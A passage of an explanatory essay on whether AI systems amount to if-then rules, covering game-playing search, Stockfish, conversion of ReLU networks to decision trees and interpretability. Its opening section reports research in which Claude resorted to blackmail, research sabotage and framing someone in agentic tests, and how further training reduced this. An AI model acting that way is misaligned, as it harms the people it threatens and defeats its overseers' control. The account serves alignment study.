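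They concluded that the blackmail came mostly from a gap in Claude's later training, rather than from training that had accidentally encouraged it. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations, while in the tests Claude could take actions with tools. They think Claude responded to this unfamiliar situation by falling back on patterns from its original training text, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more often in one test when the story gave the AI a different name.

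The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the AI behaves well (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
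| More of the same (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who has an ethical dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Training on advice conversations worked surprisingly well, given that the user makes the decision in them and the AI only helps. Its effects also carried over better to other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved scores on those tests but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best on a broader assessment.

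Claude wrote the example answers and then revised them to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. When the researchers left out the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so having advice in the data wasn't enough by itself.

Hand-written rules work differently. MYCIN's tetracycline rule worked without the reason behind it, whereas with Claude, examples that included reasons had a much larger effect than examples of good behaviour alone. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. So developers can change what a model does, sometimes a great deal, but they have to test how far each change extends to other situations.

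### Written principles and executed rules

Anthropic also writes down how Claude should act and why, in a document it calls a constitution. People write this document, as they wrote the rules of expert systems, but it influences the model in a different way.

To make the advice data, the researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude write dilemmas related to them. Claude then answered each dilemma and revised its answer with the relevant section in view. Training adjusted the parameters to make answers like these more probable. In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

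When the finished model answers a question, no line of code compares the answer with the constitution. Deleting MYCIN's rule about tetracycline would have stopped the program from applying it the next time it ran, but if Anthropic deletes a sentence from the constitution, the parameters of its existing models stay the same until it retrains them. A program applies a rule whenever the rule's conditions are true, while training on a principle only makes some behaviour more or less likely. A blackmail rate of 19% is a large improvement, but it would be unexpected in a program with a working rule against blackmail.

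The researchers checked whether models had learned to recite the constitution without acting on it. Models that remembered the document better also tended to give better answers to open questions and to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than the wording. But a model's answers still differed depending on whether the question asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, so the training had not fully connected the principles to the model's own conduct.

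Developers can also put principles directly into the text that a model receives before a conversation. The program turns these into tokens, as it does the user's question, and they affect the reply by changing the probabilities. They may have a strong effect, but the code doesn't enforce them. In one variation, the researchers trained the model on examples of an AI behaving well, preceded by an instruction to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals. They report that this reduced misbehaviour, although the instruction on its own made it worse. Developers who need a guarantee, for example that a model can't send an email without a person's approval, have to write an ordinary conditional in the code around the model.

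## Tree search guided by trained networks, from 2016

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Chess programmers, such as Deep Blue's designers, could write a formula for who is ahead. But according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, nobody found rules of thumb that worked well for Go, so programs had to learn the knowledge instead. After decades of work, the best programs still played only as well as human amateurs.

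AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, combined a hand-written search with two trained networks: a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which estimates who will win (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). DeepMind trained AlphaGo on thousands of games between experts, then had it play against versions of itself.

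### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo's search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The name refers to the casino, because older programs judged a position by playing random games from it to the end and counting the wins. AlphaGo still used quick games of this kind alongside its value network. Its successor AlphaZero relied on a single network for both the suggestions and the estimates, and repeated four steps:

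1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then the reply with the highest score, and so on until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. Expansion: it adds that position and its legal moves to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the network gives each of those moves a probability and estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If the game is already over, the program uses the actual result.
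4. Backup: the program returns along the path and updates the average result of every move on it. It reverses the sign at each turn, since a good result for one player is a bad one for the other.

The score in the selection step, as the review *Beyond Games* (2023) gives it, is:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result so far from examining the move, and P is the probability that the network gave it. N is the number of times the search has passed through the current position, and n is how many of those times it chose this move. The constant c sets how much the program explores. (In AlphaZero it grows slowly during the search, as *AlphaViT* (2024) points out.)

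Suppose c is 1.5 and N is 24. Move A has a Q of 0.5, a P of 0.6 and an n of 20. Move B has a Q of 0.4, a P of 0.3 and an n of 4. The other legal moves share the remaining probability, and none of them scores high enough to be chosen.

score of A = 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.6 × √24 / 21 = 0.71

score of B = 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.3 × √24 / 5 = 0.84

The program examines B next because it has hardly looked at B, even though A has the better average and the network rated A higher. If the new position is bad for the program, at −0.2, B's average over five visits drops to 0.28 and its score to about 0.66. A's score is still 0.71, so the program goes back to A. When its time runs out, it plays the move it has examined most often.

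Minimax would judge B by the opponent's best reply, while this method averages its evaluations of all the positions it has examined below B. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's mistakes tend to cancel out. Minimax can carry the largest mistake up to the choice of move.

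### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its move 37 in the second game became famous because it went against centuries of teaching. In *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind puts the chance of the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, explains on Google Arts & Culture that this was AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a player was to choose it.

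So a program that only copied its expert games would almost never have played move 37. Presumably the search, and what AlphaGo had learned from playing itself, outweighed the human habit. The move counts against the authorship claim, since it helped to win the game and neither the programmers nor the expert players had recommended it. Lee had thought AlphaGo only calculated probabilities, but after seeing the move he said, "Surely AlphaGo is creative." His surprise doesn't prove that it was, for the reasons Halpern gave against Turing.

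Lee won the fourth game with a move to which AlphaGo had assigned an equally low probability. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) reports that AlphaGo held a strong position until Lee's brilliant move 78, then made a mistake on its next turn. AlphaGo had no rule for that turn that DeepMind could have looked up and corrected.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaZero without expert games. It started with random parameters and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi only by playing against itself, with a separate network for each game. In chess it played Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer championship with alpha-beta search and a hand-written evaluation function. DeepMind reported a short match first and a longer one a year later, in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018).

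| Match | AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | Positions a second, AlphaZero | Positions a second, Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, 100 games | 28, 72, 0 | 80,000 | 70 million |
| 2018, 1,000 games | 155, 839, 6 | 60,000 | about 60 million |

The longer match is better evidence. In 2017 both programs had exactly one minute for each move, but in 2018 they each had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, so they could spend more time on difficult positions. AlphaZero also beat a version of Stockfish with a strong library of openings. The search speeds don't measure how much computation each program did, though, because AlphaZero did far more arithmetic for each position and ran on special chips that Stockfish couldn't use.

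People supplied much of AlphaZero. They gave it the rules of chess, which the search uses to work out the position after each move and to recognise the end of a game. They matched the network's inputs and outputs to the board, with 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares. They also wrote the search procedure, set it to repeat 800 times for each move in training, and decided what training should reward. But they didn't give it piece values, openings or advice about keeping the king safe.

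Everything else came from 44 million training games, which took nine hours on thousands of chips. Training shifted the network's estimate of the result towards each game's actual result, and its move probabilities towards each move's share of visits in the search. If the search had visited A 20 times and B five times, the targets would be 80% and 20%. The network therefore learned to estimate in one step what the search had found through hundreds of repetitions, and the next search began from better estimates.

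By the end of training, AlphaZero had found the most common human openings on its own. It also sacrificed pieces for long-term advantages more readily than traditional programs, which stay closer to Shannon's piece values. The authorship claim is true of AlphaZero's search but false of nearly all its chess knowledge. The execution claim is weaker than it was for Deep Blue, because the network does millions of multiplications for every few comparisons the search makes.

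DeepMind's next program, MuZero, also learned to predict the results of moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes a network that turns the board into a list of numbers and predicts how a move will change those numbers. The search, which people still wrote, can therefore look ahead without the written rules of the game. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in all three board games and also did very well at video games.

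### Stockfish's trained evaluation

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers kept the program's search but added a small neural network, known as NNUE, alongside its hand-written evaluation function. Most of the board stays the same after a move, so the program only has to recalculate part of the network. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the network still roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine each second. In one test of 60,000 games described in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543.

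The hand-written function stayed in the program for a few more years but contributed less and less. By July 2023, removing it weakened the program by only about 2 Elo points, according to developers' notes reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023). Stockfish 16.1 removed it in 2024, but *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) still describes the later Stockfish 17 as using handcrafted evaluation functions.

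Human chess rules still influenced Stockfish's evaluation after a network replaced the hand-written function, because the developers trained early networks to reproduce the scores of older versions that used that function. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

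The resulting program, Stockfish, is the strongest chess program in the world, and it still runs alpha-beta search, with all its conditionals. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. On the fastest computers, Stockfish 18 could examine over 500 million positions a second. Calling a chess program a pile of if statements is therefore still accurate for much of what Stockfish executes, but not for how it judges a position.

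### Chess without a coded search

In all these programs, people wrote the code that looks ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without such code. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second each, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

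To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never examines the opponent's replies. Memorization can't explain its play, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, its rating was only 2299, perhaps because they exploit its occasional tactical blunders more reliably.

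The researchers also ran a tournament between programs, and the table shows the resulting ratings. AlphaZero and Leela each had two network-only versions, and the table includes only the stronger one.

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| The 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds for each legal move | not tested | 2711 |

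Search was worth over 400 rating points to both AlphaZero and Leela, so a hand-coded search still helps a great deal. The transformer came within about 400 points of the Stockfish setting that produced its training data. Because Stockfish generated that data by searching, the experiment shows that a network can learn much of what a search finds, but it doesn't show that chess skill can arise without search.

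The program also needed two hand-written conditionals when it played on Lichess. The network's input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. For such a move, the code sets the chance of winning to 50%. The network also tended to delay finishing games it was winning easily, because it rated several moves as equally perfect. If its top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the code played whichever of them Stockfish ranked highest. Stockfish uses search, so the 2895 rating wasn't earned entirely without it.

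### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network without a coded search might play well by combining a great many rules of thumb, such as "attack two pieces at once". This would support a version of the explanation claim, even if nobody had written the rules. Or training might have produced something like look-ahead inside the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead in the network that suggests Leela's moves, with the search switched off.

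That network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each square of the board as a token. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a smaller version of Leela did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

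To test this, they altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the best move changed. They ran the network on both versions and copied its internal numbers for one square from the altered puzzle into the original. When they did this for the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example), the network's confidence in the right first move fell, on average, by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the square of the first move and the one they had altered, the next most influential square would typically have lowered it only to about 37%.

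They also found a part of the network's attention that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of its values to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. They then trained a simple program to read the later move's square from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the network's parameters were random.

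These results are strong evidence that Leela's network sometimes looks ahead. Because the researchers picked hard positions, the results don't show how often it does so in ordinary ones. They also don't show whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it does: disrupting one good line often made the network choose another. Cruz also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the mechanism varied with the type of position.

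Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first partway through its layers but not at the end. Most of the solutions were sacrifices, which the network usually replaced with quiet moves, even though its look-ahead was working normally. When the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

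No programmer wrote either the preference for safe moves in Leela's network or its calculation about future moves. The preference is much like a rule of thumb, so the explanation claim is partly true of the network. But any good explanation of its play also has to include the calculation, which the preference sometimes overrides.

### Searching for proofs

In mathematics, a trained network can suggest proof steps while hand-written rules check whether they are valid. DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs written in Lean, the proof checker that later accepted the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Suppose AlphaProof has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The network might suggest treating even and odd numbers separately. Lean accepts this step and returns two smaller problems. If the network then proposes, for the odd case, that n² is even, Lean rejects the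 step and the search tries another.

According to Nature Asia (2025), the developers automatically translated mathematical statements into Lean's language, which gave them 80 million problems. AlphaProof learned to prove them by reinforcement learning, which makes successful choices more likely. Nobody had to supply the proofs, because Lean could check whether an attempt had succeeded, just as the rules of chess determined who had won AlphaZero's games. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, equal to a silver medal.

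All four claims fit the checker fairly well, since people wrote its rules, its work is testing whether steps obey them, and a broken rule explains each rejection. Only the equivalence claim fits the network's choice of what to try. Lean's rules permit endless correct but useless steps, such as adding zero to both sides of an equation, and don't identify which step leads to a proof. The checker also can't detect whether the problem was translated into Lean as intended. If the translation accidentally leaves out a condition, AlphaProof may correctly prove a different statement from the intended one.

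## Rewriting neural networks as decision trees, from 2018

The equivalence claim has been true of every program so far, but usually for reasons that would persuade nobody. A list with a separate rule for every position could replace a chess network, but it would only record the network's answers. The argument is much better for one common type of neural network, built from ReLU units. These units pass on positive totals and turn negative ones into zero. Mathematicians have proved that any such network gives exactly the same answers as some decision tree, which is a set of if-then rules. Anyone who has the network's weights can work out the tree.

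### One formula for each region

A unit is "on" when its total is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is multiplying by fixed weights and adding, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula, such as 2x − 1. The same formula applies to every input that turns on the same units. The inputs that share a formula make up a linear region.

A network with two layers of two units is small enough to work through. This one, with invented weights, takes a number x and estimates x²:

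a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(−x)

c = ReLU(a + b − 0.5)

d = ReLU(a + b − 1.5)

output = 2c + 2d

If x is 1.2, then a is 1.2, b is 0 and c is 0.7. The total for d is −0.3, so d is 0. The output is 1.4, close to the true square, 1.44. Only a and c are on, so the formula in this region is 2(x − 0.5), or 2x − 1.

The network becomes a tree that tests one unit at a time, starting with the first layer. The test for a is whether x is above 0. Tests for later units depend on the earlier answers. If a is on and b is off, the total for c is x − 0.5, so c is on when x is above 0.5. If a is off and b is on, the total is −x − 0.5, so c is on when x is below −0.5. With two outcomes for each of four units, the tree has 2⁴ = 16 leaves.

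Most of these leaves are impossible to reach. For example, x can't be both above and below zero, and d can't be on when c is off. Without the impossible paths, the tree is:

```
if x > 0:
    if x > 1.5: output 4x − 4
    otherwise, if x > 0.5: output 2x − 1
    otherwise: output 0
otherwise:
    if x < −1.5: output −4x − 4
    otherwise, if x < −0.5: output −2x − 1
    otherwise: output 0
```

The two leaves that output 0 lie next to each other, so the network has five linear regions. The network only approximates x², but the tree matches the network exactly for every x.

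Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, did the same with a trained network of this shape. Its units shrank negative totals instead of setting them to zero, but this doesn't change the method. Aytekin removed the impossible paths, which left 5 of the 16 leaves. The remaining boundaries weren't symmetrical around zero, which shows that the network hadn't learned that x and −x have the same square. The tree for the invented network is just as informative. It uses 4x − 4 for every x above 1.5, so it estimates the square of 10 as 36. For networks this small, both the equivalence claim and the explanation claim are true.

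Other researchers had published similar conversions. Chu and colleagues turned such networks into equivalent sets of linear formulas in 2018, and Nguyen and colleagues turned them into trees in 2020, according to *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025). In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) proved that a special type of network, whose output is constant within each region, is equivalent to a decision tree. They wanted to get better trees by training networks, and this worked better at predicting the properties of molecules than other ways of training the same kind of tree. In *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2023) gave a formal proof that covers every ReLU network without loops.

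Some of these researchers made strong claims about how well the trees explain networks. Aytekin wrote in the abstract of the paper's first version that the equivalence "makes the black-box understanding obsolete", but removed this from the abstract of the final version two weeks later. Villani and McBurney write that computing the tree lets people fully comprehend a network's behaviour, but for most networks this is irrelevant because, as they also write, finding and storing all the regions is a challenge.

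### How quickly the tree grows

Every extra unit can double the number of leaves. Aytekin points out that 64 units in the first layer alone produce at least 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 quintillion, including impossible ones.

How much removing them helps depends on the number of inputs. With one input, each unit in the first layer switches on or off at a single point on a line, and 64 points cut a line into 65 pieces. With two inputs, each unit switches along a straight line across a plane. In general, m units and n inputs give at most this many regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m:

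C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

| Number of inputs | Most regions that 64 first-layer units can create |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 2,081 |
| 4 | 679,121 |
| 10 | about 184 billion |
| 64 or more | 2⁶⁴, about 18 quintillion |

Even a small photograph has thousands of inputs, so this limit gives no protection there, and later layers can divide each region again.

The tests are also harder to read than those in a tree grown from data, where a test might be whether an email contains "prize". A unit adds up many inputs, so a test in a converted loan network might be whether 0.8 times the applicant's income, minus 1.3 times their debt, plus 0.2 times their age, is more than 4. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a single test deep in the tree could involve all 150,528 colour values.

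Smooth functions cause a different problem. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, but a curve has none, so Aytekin notes that an exact tree would need infinitely many branches. Kimi K3's feed-forward layers use a smooth function. Attention is also an obstacle because it multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. Villani and McBurney show that multiplying the outputs of two layers produces formulas more complicated than linear ones. Even Karpathy's tiny *microgpt*, which uses ReLU, therefore falls outside the theorem. Many short straight segments can replace the curves, but the tree is then only approximate, and Monke and colleagues warn that the number of regions may rise steeply. The theorem is strongest for older and simpler networks, and doesn't directly apply to the language models that many people now mean by AI.

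### Proving things about small controllers

An exact tree can be useful even if nobody reads it. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) converted networks that control simple simulated machines into trees, to prove that the machines would behave as intended. In one standard task, MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. The network receives the car's position and speed, and chooses whether to accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing. In the other, CartPole, a network with four inputs moves a cart to balance a pole.

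Their program adds a branch only if some input could reach it. It checks this with linear programming, which efficiently determines whether a set of linear conditions has a solution. One example network has two inputs, one hidden unit and three possible actions. The program turns it into a tree with three leaves, which amounts to a single rule: if the second input is above 0.001, take the third action, and otherwise take the first.

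Chang and colleagues then tried to prove that the car would reach the top from any starting point in a certain range. Testing many starting points couldn't prove this, because there are always others in between. When they checked a whole journey at once, even a network with one hidden unit took over 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) once the journey was longer than 38 steps. The equivalent tree reached 64 steps before it took that long.

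For larger networks, the researchers checked the journey in short stages. After each stage, the program drew a box around all the states the car could be in and started the next stage from the whole box. This is much faster, but it can make the results too cautious. The check was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast for CartPole over 25 steps. Because the tree and the network always choose the same action, a proof about one is also a proof about the other. The researchers suggest using the tree for the proof and the network to control the machine.

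Each controller took less than a minute to convert, but had only two or four inputs. Chang and colleagues proved that, for a given number of inputs and layers, the size of the tree grows no faster than a fixed power of the width of the network's widest layer. That power rises with the number of inputs and layers, so the method would be hard to apply to a network that steers using camera images.

### A tree with missing branches

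Monke and colleagues make the tree smaller in another way. Their program, RENTT, runs the training examples through the network, notes which units each example switches on, and builds only the branches that at least one example reaches. One of their datasets, Iris, contains measurements of 150 flowers, so its tree can't have more than 150 leaves, however large the network is.

The 2018 paper describes the tree as an exact equivalent of the network, and in its tests the outputs matched except for rounding errors. But if a new flower switches on a combination of units that no training example did, the tree has no branch for it. The program can add the branch later, but only by working it out from the network's weights, so the tree isn't fully equivalent unless the network is available to complete it. This probably matters more in larger networks, because more units can divide the inputs into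 smaller regions, and fewer of these will contain a training example.

Even the partial tree takes a lot of memory. Monke and colleagues extrapolate from smaller networks to estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden units would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes. That is far less than the method of Nguyen and colleagues, which would need over 10²³ gigabytes. But AlexNet already had 650,000 units in 2012, and Monke and colleagues say their program may still struggle with images.

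They don't expect people to read these trees either. They use the formula in the relevant leaf to calculate how much each input contributed to an answer. Popular explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate these contributions without looking inside the network, often gave different results. In test cases where the researchers knew the right explanation, only RENTT's matched it.

This is a real benefit, but explaining a single answer doesn't require a tree. Anyone with the weights can run the network once, note which units are on, and multiply out the formula, as with x = 1.2 above. The formula is exact for that input and its region, but in a large network the region may be tiny, so a slightly different input may have another formula.

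### Naming a result instead of copying it

These trees are so large because they repeat the same tests on many branches. In the full tree for 64 units, the test for the last unit appears on 2⁶³ branches, although the network contains that unit only once. Lee and Jaakkola likewise explain that a network with M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves because the leaves share parameters.

Naming each result avoids repetition. For example, if B = A + A, C = B + B and D = C + C, then D written out in full is a sum of eight As. Only 64 such lines would be needed to define a sum of 2⁶⁴ As.

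In *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, Preto and Finger (2026) use this idea to translate a ReLU network into Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. If a statement has the value v, its negation has the value 1 − v, and one way of joining two statements adds their values, up to a maximum of 1. Formulas can therefore express arithmetic, as long as every result stays between 0 and 1.

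Their program therefore rescales each unit. In one example, a unit calculates (4/3)x₁ − x₂ from inputs between 0 and 1, so its total can't exceed 4/3. The program divides the unit's output by 4/3 and multiplies the next layer's weight on that output by 4/3, which leaves the final answer unchanged. It then writes formulas for each unit separately, names the unit's output, and adds a linking formula wherever another unit uses that output.

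The translation, called a logical twin, grows polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Translating networks with 500 units took less than five seconds on average. An earlier method by the same researchers, which listed the regions, grew exponentially with the number of units.

A person can learn little from the logical version that they couldn't learn from the network itself. It has a group of formulas for each unit, and the groups are linked in the same way as the units. Someone who can't find the reason for a decision in the weights probably won't find it in the formulas. Preto and Finger acknowledge that large formulas may be hard for people to interpret. They see more promise in giving the formulas to programs that solve logic problems, for example to check that a small change to the input can't change the answer.

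A programmer could use the same trick with ordinary conditionals. The program would need one if statement for each unit, to pass on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. It would not need a tree, but it would have to contain every weight, multiplication and addition in the network, so it would just be the network's own code. A large ReLU network can be written as if-then rules either in a compact program that is mostly arithmetic or in a tree that is usually far too big to write down.

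### Shorter rules that may be wrong

Another option is to accept rules that only approximate the network. One method is distillation, which trains a simpler model to copy the network's answers. For example, a program can run the network on many inputs and then grow a decision tree from the results, as it would from emails that people had labelled. Chang and colleagues mention earlier work in which such trees did better than trees trained directly on the data. But distilled models usually perform worse than the original network, and researchers disagree on how to measure how closely they match it.

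Programs can also extract individual rules. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule as a statement that whenever the input meets one condition, the output meets another. For the network that estimates squares, one rule is that if x is above 1.5, the output is above 2. This rule is true and easy to read, but it doesn't give the exact output. Ideally, a set of rules would always be correct, cover every input, contain only a few short rules, and take little time to find.

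Researchers have worked on rule extraction for about 30 years, and many methods rely on random samples or approximations. A rule that holds for every sample may still fail on other inputs. Wurm proved that checking whether a rule holds for every input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample quickly refutes a false rule, but no method can always confirm a true one in polynomial time unless P equals NP, which most researchers doubt but nobody has disproved.

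It can be hard even to find out how large an exact tree would be. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. For a network with two hidden layers, just deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard, so it can be impractical to find out whether the network needs any conditionals or is equivalent to a single linear formula.

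The count also depends on how a region is defined, and Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use. The network that estimates squares has five regions if only the formula matters, or six if the inputs in a region must also switch on the same units. It has seven if a single point can count as a region, because a and b are both off when x is exactly 0.

These results concern the worst case, so they don't mean that every network is hard to analyse. Chang and colleagues analysed theirs quite easily. But the results undermine the idea that, because a ReLU network is equivalent to a set of rules, people can find and check those rules if they make the effort.

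### A table of every possible conversation

The theorem about trees doesn't cover smooth functions or attention. The equivalence claim still holds for large language models, as it did for *microgpt*, because the number of possible inputs is finite and a lookup table could in principle cover them all.

The table would be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible inputs of 100 tokens, which is only a short paragraph. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Kimi K3 accepts much longer inputs, yet it has fewer than 10¹³ parameters.

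The philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A team of programmers writes down every sensible typed conversation that would fit into an hour. Each time the person types a line, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it. The machine would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on what produces it.

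Block's argument doesn't support the objection, because it is about a machine that actually looks up its answers, not every system that a table could replace. A table could also hold everything a particular person would type in reply during an hour's conversation, but that wouldn't show that the person was looking up answers or lacked intelligence.

Block needed his machine to be possible only in principle, since he was arguing about what the word "intelligent" means, so the objection that nobody could ever build it doesn't defeat his argument. For claims about real systems, though, the size of the table matters. A language model can't hold a separate answer for each of 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs, so it has to calculate its answers, using the same parameters again and again. This rules out the table as a description of how the model works, though it doesn't prove that the model understands anything.

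John Searle had made a broader argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined sitting in a room, unable to read Chinese, and answering Chinese questions by following an English rulebook for matching the characters by shape. People outside might think a Chinese speaker was replying, but Searle would not understand a word. Some critics answered that the whole system of man, rulebook and room might understand Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

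Searle's argument would work just as well if he were multiplying weights with a pencil instead of following if-then rules, as people sometimes picture it. He gave much the same answer about a program that simulated every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Rewriting a network as rules therefore doesn't help settle whether it understands language. If Searle is right, no program understands language just by running, whether it tests conditions or multiplies numbers, and if he is wrong, using conditionals doesn't prevent a program from understanding.

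Any program with a finite number of possible inputs and a fixed response to each can be rewritten as a list of rules, so the equivalence can't show that AI is simpler than other software. Rewriting a network is useful when the new version makes something easier, as when Aytekin's five leaves revealed an asymmetry or Chang's trees sped up a proof. But telling a bank's customer that a list of rules exists in principle doesn't explain why a large network refused them a loan, when nobody can write the list down or find the rule that applied.

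## What researchers find inside trained models, 2022 to 2026

Nobody could write out the full list of rules equivalent to a large language model, but the model might still work by rules that people would recognise. To find out, researchers have to examine its parts. This research is called mechanistic interpretability.

The basic method is to switch off one unit, usually by fixing its output at zero or at its average, and see whether the model's answer changes. Researchers can also replace the unit's output with its output from a different run, as Jenner and colleagues did with chess puzzles. Suppose a model correctly completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. The researchers also run it on "21 + 17 =", copy one unit's output from that run into the subtraction run, and check whether 158 becomes less probable and 38 more probable. If so, the unit helps to produce the answer. Noticing that a unit is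 active during subtraction wouldn't show this, because the rest of the model might not use its output.

### Arithmetic from many small patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this method on four language models: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, a research model called Pythia, and GPT-J. Most of the details come from the smaller Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters. It treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce an answer such as 158 in one step rather than digit by digit.

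One of the model's units has a high output when a subtraction problem has a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder, or when the two numbers are identical. The model needed only about 200 units in each of 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of the units there, to do arithmetic nearly as well as it did with all of them. A program matched 91% of these units to at least one simple pattern.

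The researchers also measured how much of the behaviour the relevant parts of the model account for. They fixed every other part at its average and looked at the score of the correct answer. The result was 96%, on a scale where 0% is the score with every part switched off and 100% is the score of the whole model.

These units are the best evidence for the explanation claim in a language model. Like a rule, each has a condition and an effect. But they don't combine as if statements do. Here is a simplified version with three invented units, each of which adds to the scores of the answers that fit its pattern:

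| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 145 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
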